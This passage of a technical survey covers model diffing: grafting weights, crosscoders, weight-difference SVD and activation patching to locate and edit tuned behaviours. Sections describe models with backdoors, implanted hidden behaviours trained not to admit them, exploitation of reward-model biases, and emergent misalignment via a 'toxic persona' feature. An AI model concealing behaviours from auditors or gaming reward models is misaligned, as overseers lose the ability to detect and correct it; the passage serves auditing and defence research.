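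Panigrahi and colleagues also trained only the selected weights, starting again from the pretrained model, and usually got slightly higher accuracy than from the graft. In this case, the weights that carried the difference were also good ones to train. But training can also succeed in weights where ordinary tuning did not put the change. BitFit, a method that trains only a network's biases (the constants added inside each layer), nearly matches full tuning, yet grafting the biases of an ordinarily tuned model did not transfer the skill well.

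The 0.01% figure depends on how the sibling was trained. The researchers obtained it with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common optimiser for language models, they found no sparse graft that performed well until they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. AdamW rescales the step for each weight, which may spread a skill over many small changes. Anyone training a sibling for comparison could add the penalty, but a sibling downloaded from elsewhere was probably trained without it.

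Panigrahi and colleagues also tested grafting on GPT-2, a model that generates text. On similar classification tasks, grafting 0.05% of the weights kept 95% of the tuned model's accuracy. Later studies of text generation mostly graft whole components. Experiments with newly learned facts show that this can still locate a change after training with AdamW and no penalty on how far the weights move.

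### Switching weights from token to token

An ordinary graft uses one mixture of weights for the whole text. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the mixture change as the model reads:

weights of component c at token t = the sibling's if γ_c(t) = 1, the original's if γ_c(t) = 0

The program loads the chosen weights before processing each token. The keys and values computed at that token stay in the KV cache, so later tokens can use them even if the original's weights process those later tokens. Loos and Eberle used a simple case of this, in which one model reads the whole prompt and the other writes the answer.

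The purpose was to find where a tuned model retrieves a new fact. Patching the residual stream is poorly suited to this because it replaces everything in the stream. If a patch at a late layer changes the answer, the model may have looked up the fact at that token, or the fact may have arrived earlier from another token. Copying weights keeps the incoming stream and changes only what the model computes from it.

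Nief and colleagues tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on invented film casts. A typical prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. Using the sibling's weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly restored the tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else left accuracy close to zero.

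For some models and prompts, using the sibling's weights at one of the two places was enough. In what Nief and colleagues call *enrichment*, the sibling's weights process the first actor's name and attach the new fact to it, and the original's weights extract the fact later. In *recall*, the original's weights process the name, and the sibling's weights look up the fact at the last token. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL could often answer with tuned weights at every token except the last.

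To find the components responsible for recall, the researchers had to separate the facts from the form of the task. They used the fact that a language model trained on "A starred with B" does not learn to answer "B starred with" correctly. They fine-tuned one model, the relation model, on both orders of each pair of actors. As a control, they fine-tuned another, the task model, on only one order, so it learned how such sentences work but not the facts in the test.

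They then copied weights at the last token from the relation model into the task model. In Gemma and Llama, copying only the MLPs and the matrices that write the attention heads' output to the residual stream worked almost as well as copying the MLPs and all the attention weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. When they copied into the pretrained model instead, they also had to copy the task model's attention weights at the first actor's name and the last token. Training had therefore stored the facts mainly in late MLPs and output matrices, and the form of the task in other attention weights. Comparing only the pretrained model with the relation model would not have separated these two changes.

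The same two places mattered when Nief and colleagues tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, although each was weaker alone. Mixing weights may itself cause some of the grafted models' failures, since these models sometimes put most of their probability on words like "the". The experiments also test only the next word of a simple factual statement. An instruction such as "write in capitals" has to affect the whole answer, so it needs a different score.

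### Scoring an internal state

Sun and colleagues compare pretrained Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion weights with their instruction-tuned siblings. They score an internal state that forms when a model has taken in an instruction. Their method, Weight Patching, copies the weights of a single head or neuron from the sibling into the pretrained model and measures how much of this state returns.

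The researchers first run the sibling on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the instruction. At a fixed token position, they average the difference in the residual stream:

v = average of [z(prompt with instruction) − z(prompt without it)]

This gives one vector per layer. They add each vector to the original's residual stream and keep the one that best restores the behaviour, which they call the *anchor*. In the 3-billion-weight model it came from layer 17 of 28. For a model M and prompt x, let F(M, x) be the similarity between the anchor and M's residual stream at that layer. The restoration score of a component c is

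E(c) = average of { [F(original with c from the sibling, x) − F(original, x)] / [F(sibling, x) − F(original, x)] }

This is a form of recovery, measured on an internal state instead of the behaviour. A score of 0.1 means the component's weights alone restore a tenth of the gap. Because the division comes before the averaging, prompts with a small gap between the models can have a large influence on the average.

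For an MLP neuron, the method copies both the incoming weights, which determine when the neuron is active, and the outgoing vector, which determines what it adds to the stream. Activation patching changes only how active the neuron is. For an attention head, the method copies the query and output weights. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many recent models, so copying them would change more than one head. The head scores therefore don't reflect any change that tuning made to the key and value weights.

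Everything depends on finding a good anchor. Sun and colleagues drew their tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and obtained a reliable anchor for only six of them:

- avoiding commas
- adding a title
- dividing the answer into sections
- putting the answer in quotation marks
- highlighting a given number of sections
- writing in capitals

The other tasks gave directions too weak to use. The results therefore apply to instructions that one direction captures well, and the method would need a new test before anyone relied on it for refusal or medical advice.

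### Replacing millions of seconds with a gradient

The smallest of the three models has about 229,000 MLP neurons, and an exact score requires a separate graft for each. The researchers therefore use an approximation:

E(c) ≈ average of { [Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ] / [F(sibling, x) − F(original, x)] }

The sum runs over the weights p in component c. Δθₚ is the weight difference for p, and the derivative is the slope of the anchor score with respect to that weight in the original model. If Δθₚ is 0.02 and the slope is 3, the weight contributes 0.06. One gradient calculation provides the slopes for all components.

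Sun and colleagues compared the approximate rankings with exact ones, using three consumer graphics cards:

| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact neuron scores | Time for approximate neuron scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

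The approximation finds many of the right neurons, since two random sets of 1,000 would share less than 1%. In the larger models, though, about half of its top neurons are not in the top 1,000 by exact scoring. The approximation relies on a slope that is accurate only for small changes and is measured with every other component in its original state. Because exact scoring takes so much compute, the researchers used it on neurons in only a limited set of cases and relied on the approximation for their maps. The evidence for any particular neuron in these maps is therefore weaker than the evidence for a set of neurons that they later tested by grafting.

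### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

Activation patching and Weight Patching gave different maps, even with the same anchor and prompts. For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while Weight Patching pointed more to neurons in the early layers. There was little overlap between the two methods' highest-ranking components.

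A difference between two rankings could just mean that one of them is bad, so Sun and colleagues tested what the components do. Among components before the anchor layer, disabling a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Routing components would be expected to show this pattern, because the behaviour needs them but they cannot create the signal. Disabling the early neurons that Weight Patching found did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour, so they are good candidates for the source of the signal.

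The early neurons work as a group. No single one accounted for the behaviour, but performance collapsed abruptly once the researchers disabled a relatively small set. The effects of neurons after the anchor layer added up more evenly, and the words they made more likely were easier to interpret. These later neurons seem to turn the internal instruction into text. Attention heads after the anchor restored little on their own, even where disabling them did harm.

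Two further observations support the heads' routing role. In the sibling, the important heads attend much more to the words of the instruction than the same heads do in the original. Sun and colleagues also traced the heads' inputs backwards to find neurons whose weight changes would push each head's input in the direction that raises the anchor score. For the best-matching head, these neurons overlapped with the Weight Patching neurons by 54% to 57% on average, depending on the model. Over the top 20 heads, the average was 34% to 37%. Some overlap is expected because both rankings multiply the same weight differences by slopes derived from the same anchor score. The overlap is consistent with a path from early neurons to middle-layer heads but is not independent proof of one.

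For the early neurons, rankings based only on incoming weights resembled the full ranking much more closely than rankings based only on outgoing vectors did. Tuning seems to have had more effect on when these neurons activate than on what they output.

Components played similar roles across the six tasks, but the components filling those roles often differed. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task and tested all six, performance usually recovered most on the task used to rank the neurons. A ranking for one instruction is therefore a poor guide to where to edit for another. When the researchers grafted the top 5% of heads and neurons for each task, those chosen by Weight Patching restored a substantial part of the lost performance, and more than those chosen by activation patching. This is the most direct evidence that looking for sources helps with editing,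 though 5% of all heads and neurons is still a large edit.

### Using the scores to merge models

Model merging combines several tuned versions of one pretrained model, for instance by averaging their weights. Sun and colleagues used their component scores to decide how much each version should contribute to each head and neuron. They set negative scores to zero and made each version's share proportional to its score. If the mathematics model scores 0.03 on a neuron and the instruction model 0.01, each weight in the merged neuron is three quarters of the mathematics model's value plus one quarter of the instruction model's. If neither has a positive score, they contribute equally.

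The researchers merged versions of Llama-2-13B tuned for instructions, mathematics and code, in four combinations, and tested them on six benchmarks. Their method had the highest average in three:

| Combination | Merging by component scores | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 |

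The advantage comes from IFEval, the benchmark that supplied the six tasks. In the merge of code and instructions, the method scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for the best other merge and 35.5 for the instruction model alone. Without IFEval, at least one other method has a higher average in every combination. The scores helped preserve instruction following but did not make merging better in general. It is also unclear whether finding the source was what helped, because the comparison included no merge based on activation patching scores.

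### A better step and a finished task

An edit can make an internal state or a single decision more like the sibling's without producing the sibling's results. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from text revision. A model must meet requirements such as writing exactly 120 words and keeping certain phrases. After each draft, a program reports every remaining error, and the model gets up to eight revisions. When both models used the same prompt format, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B eventually succeeded on 47.7% of the exact-length tasks and the pretrained version on 0.6%.

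The researchers first put pretrained weights back into instruction-tuned models to see which layers the ability depends on. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing all weights in layers 21–30 cut final success from 32.5% to about 3%, and the model repeated earlier drafts more often. Replacing layers 31–41 cut success to 9.6%, but the model repeated itself less and ended much further from the required length. Both groups matter, apparently in different ways, but Jiang and colleagues warn that replacing so many weights can disrupt the model broadly, which makes it hard to assign a function to either group.

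"Finding Where to Edit a Language Model by Comparing It with an Aligned Sibling" also grafts in the other direction, from the tuned model into the pretrained one. To measure a single step, it gives the models drafts that are too long or too short and counts how often the next edit changes the length in the right direction. It measures final success on 120 separate tasks. For Llama, grafting layers 8–15 together with the output stage, which turns the residual stream into word probabilities, raised the share of edits in the right direction from 25% to 81%. Yet the grafted model completed only 10 of the 120 tasks, and the size of its edits was further from what was requested in the feedback than in the pretrained model. Copying activations also produced more edits in the right direction but worse control of their size.

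The Gemma grafts included a useful control, a set of scattered layers with a matching number of weights:

| Weights grafted into pretrained Gemma | Edits in the right direction | Tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 1 |
| Output stage | 50% | 0 |
| Scattered layers and output stage | 64% | 3 |
| Layers 21–30 | 75% | 8 |
| Layers 21–30 and output stage | 74% | 11 |
| Layers 31–41 and output stage | 34% | 1 |

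The choice of layers clearly made a difference. If the tuned Gemma's success rate of 32.5% on the full set of 480 tasks also holds for these 120, the best graft closed about a quarter of the gap. This result is provisional because it comes from the researchers' exploratory data, and they had not completed the confirmation. In Qwen3 8B, restoring pretrained weights in two groups of layers impaired revision, but grafting those tuned layers into the pretrained model did not transfer the ability. With both joint grafts, the model more often made edits that increased the length error.

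These grafts are less encouraging than the ones that Sun and colleagues chose by component, but the tasks also differed. Writing in capitals requires the model to follow one simple rule, while reaching an exact length requires it to judge the size of an edit, keep the required phrases and respond correctly to each new report. Weights that supply only one of these abilities can improve the next edit without completing the task.

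## Can the difference be read as features or directions?

Searching for individual heads, neurons or layers works poorly when tuning changes many components slightly. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 more than before along the same direction of the residual stream, and their other changes cancel out. Patching any one of them has almost no effect, but together they move the stream by 10. Comparing the two models' activations direction by direction would reveal this as one large change. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that broad behaviours such as toxicity and refusal lie in a few dimensions of the activations.

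### Features and the toxic persona

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to break an activation vector z into a sum of a few directions:

z ≈ b + f₁(z)·d₁ + f₂(z)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a fixed direction and fⱼ(z) measures how strongly that direction is present. Each direction with its strength is a *feature*, or latent, and the full set of features is a dictionary. The dictionary has many more features than z has entries, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They test its effect by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of dⱼ to the activations while the model generates text.

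Wang and colleagues used this method to find out why wrong advice on one subject makes GPT-4o misaligned on others. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using pretraining text, and then worked in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
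2. They kept 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction along the same ten features.

Steering with the ten features caused misalignment in GPT-4o and reduced it in the misaligned models. The most effective feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona ranked tenth by activation increase, and none of the nine features above it made the final list. As with neurons, the size of a feature's change was useful for choosing candidates but was a poor predictor of their effect.

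The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, and that tuning it on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest of their behaviour. The toxic persona's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the test questions showed no misalignment at that level.

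A repair might still need to target several features. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Suppressing only the toxic persona feature in a model that gives bad medical advice could therefore leave much of the false advice in place.

Wang and colleagues' case was easy in some respects, because they knew which behaviour to look for and the tuning was brief. Their dictionary was trained on pretraining text, so it may lack directions that longer post-training creates. They suggest that longer post-training might require a dictionary trained on both models.

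### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one strength fⱼ, computed from both models' activations, but a separate direction for each model:

original's activation ≈ b⁰ + Σ fⱼ·dⱼ⁰

sibling's activation ≈ b¹ + Σ fⱼ·dⱼ¹

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the sibling, training should shrink dⱼ⁰ towards zero. Researchers had therefore taken a very short dⱼ⁰ as a sign that tuning had introduced a new concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined this assumption in the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They called a feature chat-only if its direction in the pretrained model was at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. A crosscoder trained in the standard way had 3,176 such features, most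 of which were also present in the pretrained model.

The error comes from the penalty that keeps the features sparse. For each feature, the standard L1 penalty is

fⱼ · (‖dⱼ⁰‖ + ‖dⱼ¹‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the original, shortening dⱼ⁰ to zero can save more on the penalty than it costs in accuracy. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

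In the other error, *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each model. For a concept with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 with one shared feature and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 with two exclusive features. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, and the split makes it look as if tuning had removed one concept and added another.

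*Latent scaling* tests for both errors by checking how much of a chat-only feature is in the original after all. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β·fⱼ·dⱼ¹ − y‖²

where the sum runs over many tokens. The target y is first the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct and then the part that it did reconstruct. Dividing the original's β by the sibling's gives a ratio near 0 if the concept is missing from the original and near 1 if it is equally present in both. A high ratio on the unreconstructed part indicates shrinkage. On the reconstructed part, it indicates that other features already express the concept in the original. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as chat-specific if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

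They then trained a crosscoder with a method called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features per token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and using two features where one would do takes up an extra place in that limited number. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder produced passed the test. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about groups of people, and a third to false statements by the user. These distinctions could help an editor change one kind of refusal without changing another.

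To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the pretrained model's activations and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. They then measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific by vector length closed less of the gap than the rest. These results do not show what the features would do in an edited original model, which would use its own later layers.

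About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's tokens. Copying the chat model's whole activation at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features at every token. Loos and Eberle likewise found a large effect for template tokens when they exchanged caches.

Even the better crosscoder misses much of the difference. Over whole answers, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. One reason is that an exclusive feature takes up as much of the crosscoder's capacity as a shared one but improves the reconstruction of only one model instead of both.

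A *difference dictionary* is a sparse autoencoder trained on the sibling's activations minus the original's, so it avoids this competition. On the same pair of Gemma models, it closed 88% of the gap, while the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. Dictionaries can also fail altogether. A crosscoder found no usable feature in the model tuned on bad medical advice.

### Models with different architectures

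A crosscoder can compare models whose activation vectors have different lengths, so the models need no common ancestor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's "diff" tool, compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Its crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so a feature in Llama's part can help reconstruct only Llama's activations. On synthetic data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

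Qwen has a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it otherwise refused to do. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals over copyright, and amplifying it made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs, while some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Most features exclusive to one model don't affect behaviour, so each candidate needs a steering test.

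The tool gives an editor a list of possible differences and, for each, a direction in the model where the difference appears. It can't supply activations or weights to copy, because the components of unrelated models don't correspond, but a direction can sometimes be translated from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy in Llama, found the shared features closest to it, and combined Qwen's versions of those features. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way.

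This translation uses only shared features, so it cannot be used for a behaviour that depends on a feature exclusive to one model. An exclusive feature has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, even if that model represents the concept. In preliminary experiments, the method performed poorly on a model and its own fine-tune, the pair that editors usually have. Anthropic also cautions that a feature's presence does not show whether the developers intended the behaviour.

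### The leading directions of the weight difference

Directions can also come straight from the weights. Singular value decomposition writes the weight difference of a matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how well the input matches vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ and writes it along uᵢ. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps only the first term for each matrix and adds it to the untuned model.

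The method's test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 56 models has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as deferring to users, and was trained further not to admit it. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a fuller account of the truncation method, reports that the first term dominates most of the matrices. The measure is the *stable rank*, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², which is 1 if there is only one term. Singular values of 10, 3 and 1 give 110/100 = 1.1. In the adapter examined most closely, the stable rank was mostly between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the first term carried the implanted behaviour and the smaller ones carried the training to conceal it.

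Each truncated model answered 15 questions inviting a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour from the answers. At least one guess was right in 85–98% of cases for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but in only 18–38% for models trained on example conversations.

The result is weaker evidence for concentration than the higher figures suggest, because the test measures whether a model describes its behaviour. Before being trained to conceal the behaviour, the document-trained models already confessed to it 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models easier to audit in general. The researchers say they have not verified what the first term encodes. A more direct test would measure the behaviour itself, once with the first term alone and once with everything except that term.

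Ordinary post-training teaches many behaviours at once, so the one of interest is less likely to dominate. The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 biases in how reward models score answers. Keeping one term revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three terms revealed three of them. They tested only LoRA adapters.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) provides evidence from other kinds of training. Its method takes the 20 leading directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream and flags inputs with unusual activations along them. The paper tests this on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In eight of nine groups of these models, including some made with full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the method flagged at least 93% of answers to triggered prompts.

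They also examined the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model summarised the texts that activated each direction most and least. In Qwen and Llama, only about 5% of the summaries mentioned refusal (61 and 67 directions, respectively). Across the three models, 47% to 67% of the summaries mentioned multilingual text. A summary that mentions refusal doesn't prove that the direction controls it, but the counts give little reason to think that refusal would survive truncation to the first term. After ordinary post-training, the leading direction is probably about something other than refusal.

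A direction can also relate to the right subject without causing the behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the leading directions into the words they make more or less likely. One of their models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and refusal words ranked high in its weight difference. They also fine-tuned a control model on the same prompts to always refuse. In the LoRA versions, refusal words ranked just as high for the control, so the ranking was evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusal but not that a trigger could switch it off.

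Some of what looks meaningful in a weight difference comes from the shared ancestor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a weight difference acts on it. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same small model had a correlation of 0.78. After correcting for this, Khilar could usually read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights of the early layers. But restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working on 97% of triggered prompts, so editing the weights where the trigger was readable would barely have weakened it.

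### What the outputs alone can show

Comparing what two models write is a natural check on these methods, since it needs no access to the models' activations or weights. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and compared the answers in two ways. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The other method passes the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text.

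On 500 new prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, and language models rated them similarly interesting. For a version of Qwen tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder tended to pick out particular words and symbols, while the simpler method tended to pick out broader behaviour.

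Other methods that compare outputs also compete well with methods that look inside the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds the words that tuning makes more likely on ordinary text, where even a narrow fine-tune can leave a trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it did as well as any other method on their standard backdoored models. On AuditBench, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying the differences between two models' predictions worked as well as singular-value truncation. In these tests, internal access has so far added little to finding out what changed.

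Kempf and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods detected side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but neither revealed the assumption, because the tuned model never stated it in its answers to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this. Editing the model requires that access anyway, because a description of a behaviour does not identify a direction to steer or a weight to change.

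## How is a located difference turned into an edit of the original model?

Once researchers know where the original model differs from its sibling, they can edit it in several ways, some of which require the sibling for longer than others. Copying the sibling's activations into the original model requires running the sibling for every token. Other edits require the sibling only once, to supply averages, target values or a weight difference, and a few require only what researchers learned from studying it.

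### Copying activations while the model runs

The simplest edit is an activation patch that stays on whenever the model runs. In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher patched a tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gave bad medical advice. The researcher ran the clean model alongside it on the same text and replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads in the tuned model with those of the same heads in the clean model. On 36 medical questions, the tuned model gave 3 safe answers before the patch and 27 after it, which closed 89% of the gap to the clean model's 30.

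The search started from 1,008 candidates: 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, with 2,368 neurons in each slice.

1. Rank the candidates by how much tuning changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each one alone, and keep those that clearly move the model towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions.
3. Test these on school science questions, to catch patches that damage the model in general.
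4. Add them one at a time, keeping each only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a set limit.

The first step may have discarded useful candidates, since the size of a component's weight change poorly predicted its effect (a rank correlation of −0.17). The result also poses a problem for making a permanent edit. Tuning had changed the output matrices of MLP blocks, but the search selected only heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28. These heads are probably routing components, and grafting them would do nothing if their weights are the same in both models.

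As a control, the researcher patched 17 random components. They raised the medical score by 1.5, against 8.0 for the chosen heads. But the chosen heads also raised the science score by 4.3, and the random ones by only 0.2, so part of the medical gain might have been a general shift towards correct options. The researcher therefore had a language model judge written answers without knowing which method had produced them:

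| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model, unchanged | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

With the patch, the model almost matches the clean model, but no answers from the random components were judged, so this stronger test lacks the control used in the weaker one. Adding three examples to the prompt also greatly reduced unsafe answers without access to the model's internals, though nine remained.

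The method also worked on a Llama-3.1-8B model tuned in the same way, where copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30 (the clean model gave 24). This required changing the limit on the science score, because with the limit used for Qwen, the search stopped at five components and achieved little.

These results come from one training run per model, with adapters on frozen weights. They also lack a control model fine-tuned in the same way on sound medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which traces attention heads in three misaligned versions of a smaller Qwen model, includes such a control.

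### Removing a direction, and adding it

The researcher also represented the difference between the two Qwen models as a single direction, by averaging each model's residual stream over medical prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Removing this direction from the tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. If the direction were sufficient for the behaviour, adding it to the clean model should have produced bad advice.

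The direction did install the behaviour in the clean model, judged by the multiple-choice score. The model's preference for safe options fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at 19.9. But the effect was less clear in the written answers to 15 questions. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 with the real direction and to 12 with the random one, and unsafe answers rose from zero to two with the real direction and to one with the random one. A difference of one unsafe answer in 15 is no evidence that the direction installs the behaviour.

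Other experiments have installed misalignment, so this result does not show that misalignment is harder to install than to remove. Wang and colleagues installed it in GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, and Loos and Eberle did so by giving an untuned Qwen model the tuned model's cache. Sharma and Trivedi also cite work in which the average activation difference between a model and its narrow fine-tune worked as a steering vector. A single direction at one layer may have been too little for this model, and the researcher did not try copying the 17 heads' outputs in reverse.

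Copying at run time requires both models to stay in memory and process every token. Copying only at the prompt tokens would take less computation, since the sibling could stop once the answer begins. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment of this kind on a model that had become misaligned despite a defence during training. Copying the untuned model's residual stream at the prompt tokens reduced the misalignment, most of all when the copying was done in the earlier layers.

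### Imitating what tuning did to the neurons

An edit needs much less from the sibling if average activations are enough. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* compares four pretrained models with versions that DPO had made less toxic. The researchers gave the models 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. To patch a neuron in a pretrained model, they fixed its activation at its average in the tuned model over all prompts. They no longer needed the tuned model once they had these averages.

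Researchers first tested an earlier explanation, that DPO works by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the residual stream and took its weight vector w as the direction of toxicity. They then picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors vᵢ were most aligned with w. Patching these neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

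The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. A neuron with activation aᵢ adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, so it contributes aᵢ(vᵢ·w) to toxicity. This contribution falls when the activation of a toxic-aligned neuron goes down or that of an oppositely aligned neuron goes up. Activations in these models can also be slightly negative, so the researchers distinguished four groups:

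| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with toxicity | positive | smaller |
| Aligned with toxicity | negative | further below zero |
| Aligned against toxicity | positive | larger |
| Aligned against toxicity | negative | closer to zero |

DPO shifted 52% to 58% of all neurons in the helpful direction and the rest in the harmful direction. Patching only the helpful shifts closed 85% of the gap in Llama, 94% in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2. The patch can do better than DPO because it leaves out the shifts that made the text more toxic.

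The researchers then wrote a rule that imitates this pattern without using any activations from the tuned model. In each group, they selected the 55% of neurons most strongly aligned with or against w and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. For a toxic-aligned neuron, an activation of 2.00 becomes 1.98, and one of −0.20 becomes −0.202. The rule matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models:

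| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | Rule | F1: original | DPO | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

F1 measures how many words the model's continuations share with the real text of Wikipedia sentences. The rule lowered F1 by between 5% and 13% of its original score, though the researchers call the decline slight. DPO lowered it by at most 2%. Perplexity hardly changed, so checking perplexity alone would have missed this damage.

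The rule still needs labelled examples of toxic text to find w. Another version instead computes w from the difference between the embeddings of five offensive words and five friendly ones. In every model, with the same 55% of neurons, this version reduced toxicity considerably but less than DPO did. Both versions depend on the behaviour having a simple direction. Offensive language may meet this condition better than dangerous advice, which can be polite.

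The researchers applied the rule while the model was running, but exactly the same edit can be made in the weights. Multiplying aᵢ by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying vᵢ by 0.99, because the neuron adds their product. If each neuron's group is fixed in advance, rescaling the output vectors once makes the edit permanent.

### Which activation edits fit into a weight matrix?

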